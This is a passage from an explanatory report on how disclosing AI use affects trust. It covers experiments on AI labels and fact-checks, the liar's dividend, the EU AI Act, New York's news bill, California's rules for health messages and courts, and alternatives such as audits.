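People can also believe AI too readily. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, a 2025 experiment, verdicts supposedly given by ChatGPT strongly affected how accurate people thought headlines were. That influence is useful only if the verdicts are right. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested a much older model that correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its verdicts did not help people tell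 true headlines from false ones overall. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, and believed false ones more when its verdict was uncertain.

### When readers mistake origin for truth

Platforms often label AI content hoping that people will examine it more carefully. *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 433 people in China. Each read eight short posts about health and food, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four were based on known rumours. A random selection carried a red label that read, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI." Participants rated the credibility of each post from 1 to 5.

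The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points but raised that of false posts by about 0.71 points. The table shows estimated ratings relative to a true post with the label.

| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| **True posts** | +0.21 | 0 |
| **False posts** | −0.63 | +0.09 |

Readers rated true posts 0.84 points above false ones when the posts didn't carry the label. The label was meant to encourage scrutiny, but when posts carried it, readers rated true and false ones about equally.

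Lin and Zhang suggest that the label reminded readers of the belief that machines are objective, which made false posts that sounded factual more believable. The same label may have made true posts seem to lack human expertise. Alternatively, a red notice about detection may have made readers think somebody had checked the post. If the notice mentioned only that AI wrote it, they may have assumed that the check found no factual errors.

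An AI label is evidence about whether a post is true only if AI posts are true more or less often than other posts. Suppose a platform has 600 true posts and 400 false ones, and AI wrote half of each. A labelled post then has a 60% chance of being true, the same as an unlabelled one. If AI instead wrote 100 of the true posts and 300 of the false ones, the chance is 25% for a labelled post and 83% for an unlabelled one. Readers can't tell from the label alone which case applies. In the experiment, AI had written everything and the labels were random, so they contained no information about truth.

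The increase for false posts needs confirmation before anyone designs a policy around it, because the study used only four false posts and its participants were mostly young and educated. The effect was also larger for food than for disease. When Altay and Gilardi labelled headlines in Britain and the United States, both true and false ones lost credibility. Lin and Zhang point out that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China, which may explain the difference.

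If the result holds, a platform that put the same label on an AI-written rumour and an institution's AI-written correction would help the rumour and hurt the correction. Lin and Zhang propose testing a second label that warns readers when nobody has independently verified the information. A fact-checker could also state separately who wrote a correction and who checked its evidence.

### Coverage against belief

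Even if AI makes each correction less convincing, it may let a fact-checker publish enough extra corrections to come out ahead. An example with invented numbers shows how many it would need. Suppose readers give a false claim a probability *p* of being true, then see a fact-checker call it false. If they think the fact-checker is right with probability *r*, whether a claim is true or false, the probability they should now give the claim is

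*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

When *p* is 50%, this simplifies to 1 − *r*. A fact-checker that readers see as 90% reliable cuts belief in the claim from 50% to 10%, a fall of 40 percentage points. One they see as 80% reliable cuts it to 20%, a fall of 30 points. If using AI lowers a fact-checker's perceived reliability from 90% to 80%, the fact-checker must publish about 133 corrections (100 × 40 ÷ 30) to remove as much false belief as 100 did before.

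This calculation assumes that every correction is right, reaches the same number of people and concerns an equally harmful claim. It also assumes that readers start undecided. Lost trust matters more when they already believe the falsehood. If they start out 80% sure that the claim is true, the more trusted fact-checker cuts their belief by about 49 percentage points and the less trusted one by 30, so the fact-checker would need 164 corrections instead of 133.

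The result also depends on whether distrust of AI corrections spreads to human-made ones. Suppose a fact-checker publishes 100 human-made corrections, which reduce belief by a total of 4,000 points, and then adds 20 made with AI. If readers doubt only the AI corrections, the total reduction rises to 4,600. If they come to see all 120 as 80% reliable, it falls to 3,600. In that case, the fact-checker would need at least 34 AI corrections for every 100 human ones to do better than it would without AI.

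A wrong correction does more harm than a missing one because it misleads people about a true claim. Suppose one in ten AI corrections wrongly calls a true claim false, and readers see the corrections as 80% reliable. Out of 100 corrections, 90 each lower belief in a false claim by 30 percentage points, but the other 10 each lower belief in a true claim by the same amount. The net gain is 2,400 points, so it would take 167 such corrections to match 100 accurate human corrections that readers see as 90% reliable. Lower trust does limit the harm from mistakes, since each one would lower belief in a true claim by 40 points if readers still saw the fact-checker as 90% reliable.

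X's experience suggests that AI can increase output by more than a third. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. With the invented figures above, 186 notes at 80% would remove about 40% more false belief than 100 notes at 90%, even if distrust spread to every note. When X's AI writer and another writer both proposed a note on a post, X's was first 60% of the time, excluding deleted notes. The example doesn't count the benefit of speed, which is that an early correction can reach people before they share the post.

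A small fact-checking organisation may not get the same increase. If people still have to gather and check all the evidence and AI saves time only on drafting, the organisation might publish 10% more. That would not make up for a fall in perceived reliability from 90% to 80%.

### The liar's dividend

AI fakes can also help people deny things that really happened. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. As the public learns that fakes are common, someone caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly claim it is fake.

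Suppose voters think a politician is equally likely to be corrupt or honest, and that a video of bribe-taking would surface for 40 in 100 corrupt politicians. If a fake video would surface for only 1 in 100 honest politicians, voters who see a video should be about 98% sure the politician is corrupt. If fakes would surface for 10 in 100 honest politicians, voters should be only 80% sure, even when the video is real.

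The best experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025), which reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, then saw invented responses from the politicians. When the report was text, politicians who falsely called it misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic largely failed against video, and it did not reduce general trust in the media.

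Video may offer less protection now, because realistic AI video has spread since the experiments. Full Fact (2026) reports a March 2026 YouGov poll in which only 3% of UK adults said they found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. The poll measured confidence, though, and did not test whether people would accept a politician's denial.

A fact-checker's own use of AI could make such a denial easier. A politician could point to the AI notice on a fact-check and claim that its evidence is AI-made too. None of the experiments described here tested this. The tactic would probably work best against organisations that use AI to produce images, video or audio, as 37.2% of those in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey do. It should work less well if the fact-checker used AI only to find the claim and readers can open the original recording.

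An AI fact-checker could also give a liar the excuse directly, by mistakenly calling genuine footage fake. R Street found that AI accounts on X tagged manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for human writers. Many of those tags may be right, but Li and Bakker's AI writer had little or no advantage over people on some subjects, including AI-generated content. They note that their system lacked tools such as reverse image search.

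X's own AI note writer guards against one version of this mistake. Before it can publish a note claiming that a picture is out of context, another model must find the exact same picture in the source the note cites. Readers can then follow the link and compare the two. That works for an old photograph with a false caption, but a video that AI made from scratch may have no original to link to, and most readers will have to take somebody's word that it is fake.

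## What laws and professional rules require

In most of the experiments, the source or the researchers chose whether to disclose the use of AI. Some institutions no longer have that choice, because lawmakers and courts have begun to require disclosure. But many of the new rules don't apply if a person has checked the AI's work.

### News in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the disclosure requirement in place.

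The duty extends beyond newspapers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count public health, the administration of justice and debated scientific developments as matters of public interest. One example is a weather agency's storm warning on social media. Private correspondence doesn't count as published text, so a doctor's message to a patient falls outside this part of the Act.

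A publisher does not have to disclose AI use if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the guidelines, reviewers must know the subject and examine the substance, including checking the facts. A grammar check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

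A newspaper that meets these conditions can publish an AI-written article without mentioning AI. It should disclose who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them, but may do so in its website's terms and conditions. Under the same guidelines, terms of use are not an acceptable place for an AI label, because people often don't read them.

Responsibility can also be unclear when one company supplies text to another. A publisher is responsible for AI that a freelancer uses on its behalf and under its control, but a company that only distributes other people's AI content is not. The Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that included invented books and came from a partner company. If a European newspaper had done the same, the partner might have been the one required to label the list.

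Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a local newspaper with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

### The New York bill

New York's legislature passed a similar bill for news in June 2026, with bipartisan support in both chambers, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. The bill, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), would require a label at the top of any news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI. The state attorney general could seek a court order against violators, and a court could fine them $1,000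 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

The bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration. American copyright law protects only what a human author has contributed, so this exception also depends on human involvement, but of a different kind. An editor who checks an AI draft carefully may add nothing that copyright would protect, while one who rewrites it may never check a fact. The two laws could then treat the same article differently, assuming that somebody holds editorial responsibility for it:

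| What the editor does with an AI draft | EU | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes it unread | Label | Label |
| Checks every fact and changes nothing | No label | Probably a label |
| Rewrites it freely but checks no facts | Label | Probably no label |

The EU's test is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether the facts are right. New York's test is also vague, because people can register works that are only partly human-made, and the bill does not specify how much of an article a human must write.

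Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, sees a similar problem with the word "substantially". In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, Schellmann warns that newsrooms acting in good faith could break the law because they can't tell what the word covers. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects on constitutional grounds, arguing that the state would be forcing publishers to take a position on a public controversy and that officials could use court orders to censor critics. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild union, supports the bill because newsrooms can change or ignore their own AI policies whenever they like.

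The bill was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision on 4 November 2026, according to *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), a statement by the New York advocacy group NYPIRG. She has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and it would take effect 60 days after becoming law. Later in November, Hochul vetoed a different bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she did so partly because it might violate free-speech protections. The news bill covers a narrower range of content, but courts protect news more than advertising or other commercial speech.

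### Messages from a doctor

Since 2025, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) has required clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices to disclose when generative AI has produced a message about a patient's health. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of a phone message. Providers must also tell patients how to reach a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

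California law does not require providers to disclose the use of AI in a message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed". For example, a doctor who edits an AI draft about a patient's dizziness and sends it need not tell the patient that AI drafted it. The reviewer doesn't have to be the patient's own doctor, and the law does not define how careful the review must be.

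The April 2024 version of the bill would have required a reviewed message to disclose both that AI had generated it and that a human had reviewed it (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2024). By the end of June, legislators had amended the bill to exempt reviewed messages instead (Medical Board of California, later analysis, 2024).

The change affects what patients can learn from a notice. Suppose a clinic sends 100 AI-written messages and a doctor reviews 90 of them. Under the April version, all 100 would carry a notice, and 90 would mention the review. Under the final law, only the 10 unreviewed messages need one. A patient who knows the law can take a notice as a sign that no clinician read the message, but cannot tell which of the clinic's other messages began as AI drafts.

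### Judges and lawyers

California's court rules require less disclosure of AI use from judges deciding cases than from court staff producing work for the public. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) required every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on it by 15 December 2025. The policy must require court staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases, to label any work for the public that consists entirely of AI output. The label must identify the system and describe how the court used it. A judge who uses AI to decide a case or write a ruling "should consider" disclosing it but is not required to.

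Even the rule for leaflets is easy to avoid, because it covers only works that consist entirely of AI output, and adding one human-written sentence exempts a work. An earlier model policy asked for disclosure when AI had produced a "substantial" portion of a public document, according to Bloomberg Law's *California State Courts Given Model Policy for Generative AI Use* (2025).

Other courts also leave disclosure largely to the judge. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 warns against delegating decisions to AI and advises users to verify its output and consider whether to disclose its use, according to the Administrative Office's letter to Senator Grassley. In England and Wales, judicial guidance updated in October 2025 makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name, but they don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind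 a judgment.

Lawyers are also responsible for what they file, but courts question them more closely about AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that AI had not drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against traditional legal sources. Other American judges have set their own requirements. The English guidance does not expect lawyers to mention AI if they use it responsibly, but a judge may ask them to confirm that they have checked their citations. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could face proceedings for contempt of court.

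Judges differ from lawyers in ways that could justify different rules. Judges have long kept their deliberations private, including the help they get from clerks, and they publish reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal. A lawyer who cites an invented case also wastes the time of the court and the other side. But a judge's mistake can decide the case, and the litigant usually cannot ask how the judge used AI. Fine and colleagues' results also suggest that the public cares whether judges use AI to reach decisions.

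### What journals and funders ask

Scientific authors usually have to disclose AI use even though they take full responsibility for their papers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to describe their use of AI in the cover letter and in the paper. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, asks authors to document their use of language models but exempts AI used only to improve the grammar and style of their own writing.

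The rules for reviewers mainly protect unpublished work. Springer Nature asks reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools, and to declare any use of AI in assessing a paper. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has barred its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Since September 2025, it has also refused to regard applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. The US National Science Foundation instead encourages applicants to state whether and how they used AI.

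Journals have a better reason than newspapers to want AI use disclosed even after a person has reviewed the output. News readers mostly need to know whether the facts are right, but scientists may need to repeat the work, and the choice of AI system can affect the result. This reason is stronger when AI analysed the data than when it improved a paragraph.

### Should human review remove the duty?

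The main argument for the exception is that responsibility matters more than the tool. Newspapers do not disclose which paragraphs an editor rewrote, and a patient can complain about bad advice whoever drafted it. The exception also rewards careful work, since an institution can avoid the disclosure penalty by checking what AI writes. If every doctor who used AI had to disclose it, most doctors would soon be giving the notice, and it would no longer help patients tell careful doctors from careless ones.

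If institutions label only unreviewed work, readers who assume that nobody supervised "AI-generated" text will be right. But an institution that voluntarily labels reviewed work will then seem to have skipped the review, unless it also mentions the reviewer.

Most Americans in the Pew survey, however, thought it important for healthcare providers to disclose AI use, and the question did not exclude reviewed messages. They may want to know for reasons other than accuracy. Someone who receives a kind letter about a cancer scan may care whether the doctor wrote it, even if every fact is correct.

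Another problem is that people outside the institution cannot see the review. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, doctors often sent faulty AI drafts unchanged. If the doctors had read and reviewed those messages, the California exemption would cover them, and patients would not learn that AI had written the mistakes.

A legal exemption also does not protect an institution from the exposure penalty. In Long's experiment, the CDC lost trust even though the news reports did not accuse it of breaking any law. A clinic that relies on the exemption may face the same reaction if a journalist writes about its software. The clinic could truthfully reply that a doctor had read every message, but patients might still feel that it had hidden something from them.

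### When a mandate changes behaviour

A disclosure mandate can reduce the disadvantage of being honest about AI use. If two newspapers use AI and only one discloses it, some readers may switch to the other in the mistaken belief that people write everything there. If both disclose it, those readers have less reason to switch. Disclosure may still lower trust, as Schilke and Reimann found even when it was mandatory, but the loss of trust would be spread more evenly among organizations that use AI.

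This works only if concealment is risky. Add a fine *F*, measured in the same units as lost trust, to the earlier rule for when concealment pays:

*q*(*e* + *F*) < *d*

In the earlier example, the disclosure penalty *d* was 0.5 points and the exposure penalty *e* was 1.2. If the chance of being caught, *q*, is 2%, the fine must be equivalent to losing 23.8 points of trust for disclosure to be the better choice. If *q* is 20%, a fine equivalent to 1.3 points is enough. New York's $1,000 fine looks weak by this measure, because at a 2% chance of being caught, its average cost is $20. When enforcement is poor, a disclosure mandate mostly penalises the people who obey it, and low compliance with journal policies suggests that many authors do not obey them.

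To make AI text easier to detect, the AI Act also requires companies that provide generative AI to add machine-readable marks to its output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text written by its Claude models. The marks should raise *q*, but people can still avoid them by rewriting the text in their own words or using a tool that does not add them.

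But a mark can't show whether an editor checked the article. Suppose regulators can identify half of all AI-written articles, but can prove inadequate review in only a tenth of those. A publisher that skips both the review and the label has only a 5% chance of punishment. The human-review exception therefore makes the labelling duty harder to enforce, unless publishers have to show how they reviewed each text. The European Commission expects anyone who relies on the exception to be able to show they met its conditions, so a careful newsroom will record who checked an article and what they changed.

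### Policies, audits, error records and certificates

Publishing an AI policy is the easiest alternative to labelling each item. Readers seem to want one. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative reports that more than 60% of respondents in a Trusting News survey said news organisations should use AI only if they have clear ethical guidelines. A policy also lets readers and staff point out when an institution breaks its own rules. But it only describes what should happen. The Sacramento Bee published a serious error despite its policy of reviewing AI-written articles.

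An outside auditor could check whether AI-assisted articles were properly reviewed by choosing 30 at random, asking for the record of each review and checking the facts again. If 10% of the reviews were careless and the auditor could recognise them, the chance of finding at least one would be 96%. If only 2% were careless, the chance would be 45%, so small audits are better at detecting frequent carelessness than rare lapses. Auditors could do the same for patient messages without publishing them. Courts would be harder to audit, because outside scrutiny of how a judge reached a decision might threaten the judge's independence.

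Error records are closer to what the public needs to know, which is how often the institution gets things wrong. A newspaper could publish its correction rates for AI-assisted and other articles, and a court could count the orders it withdrew. But an institution that looks harder for mistakes finds more of them, so an honest newspaper may appear less reliable than a careless one. Small differences can also mislead. If one newspaper corrects 5 of its 1,000 AI-assisted articles and another corrects 10, the difference could easily be due to chance. Outside auditors could make the comparison fairer by checking a random sample of each newspaper's articles in the same way.

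Independent certification is easier for the public to use, because people can recognise a trusted name without reading an audit. It mattered to patients when they chose between AI-assisted visits. But a certificate for an AI system does not cover how a tired doctor uses it, and an institution that pays for its own certificate may choose a lenient certifier. Certification is also a credence good, because most people can't judge the certifier's work.

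Lawmakers could combine these approaches by keeping the human-review exception only for institutions that let an auditor test their reviews and publish the results. A clinic could then send checked AI drafts without a notice on each one, and patients could look up how many mistakes its reviewers missed. A small newspaper that couldn't afford the audit could label its AI-written articles instead.
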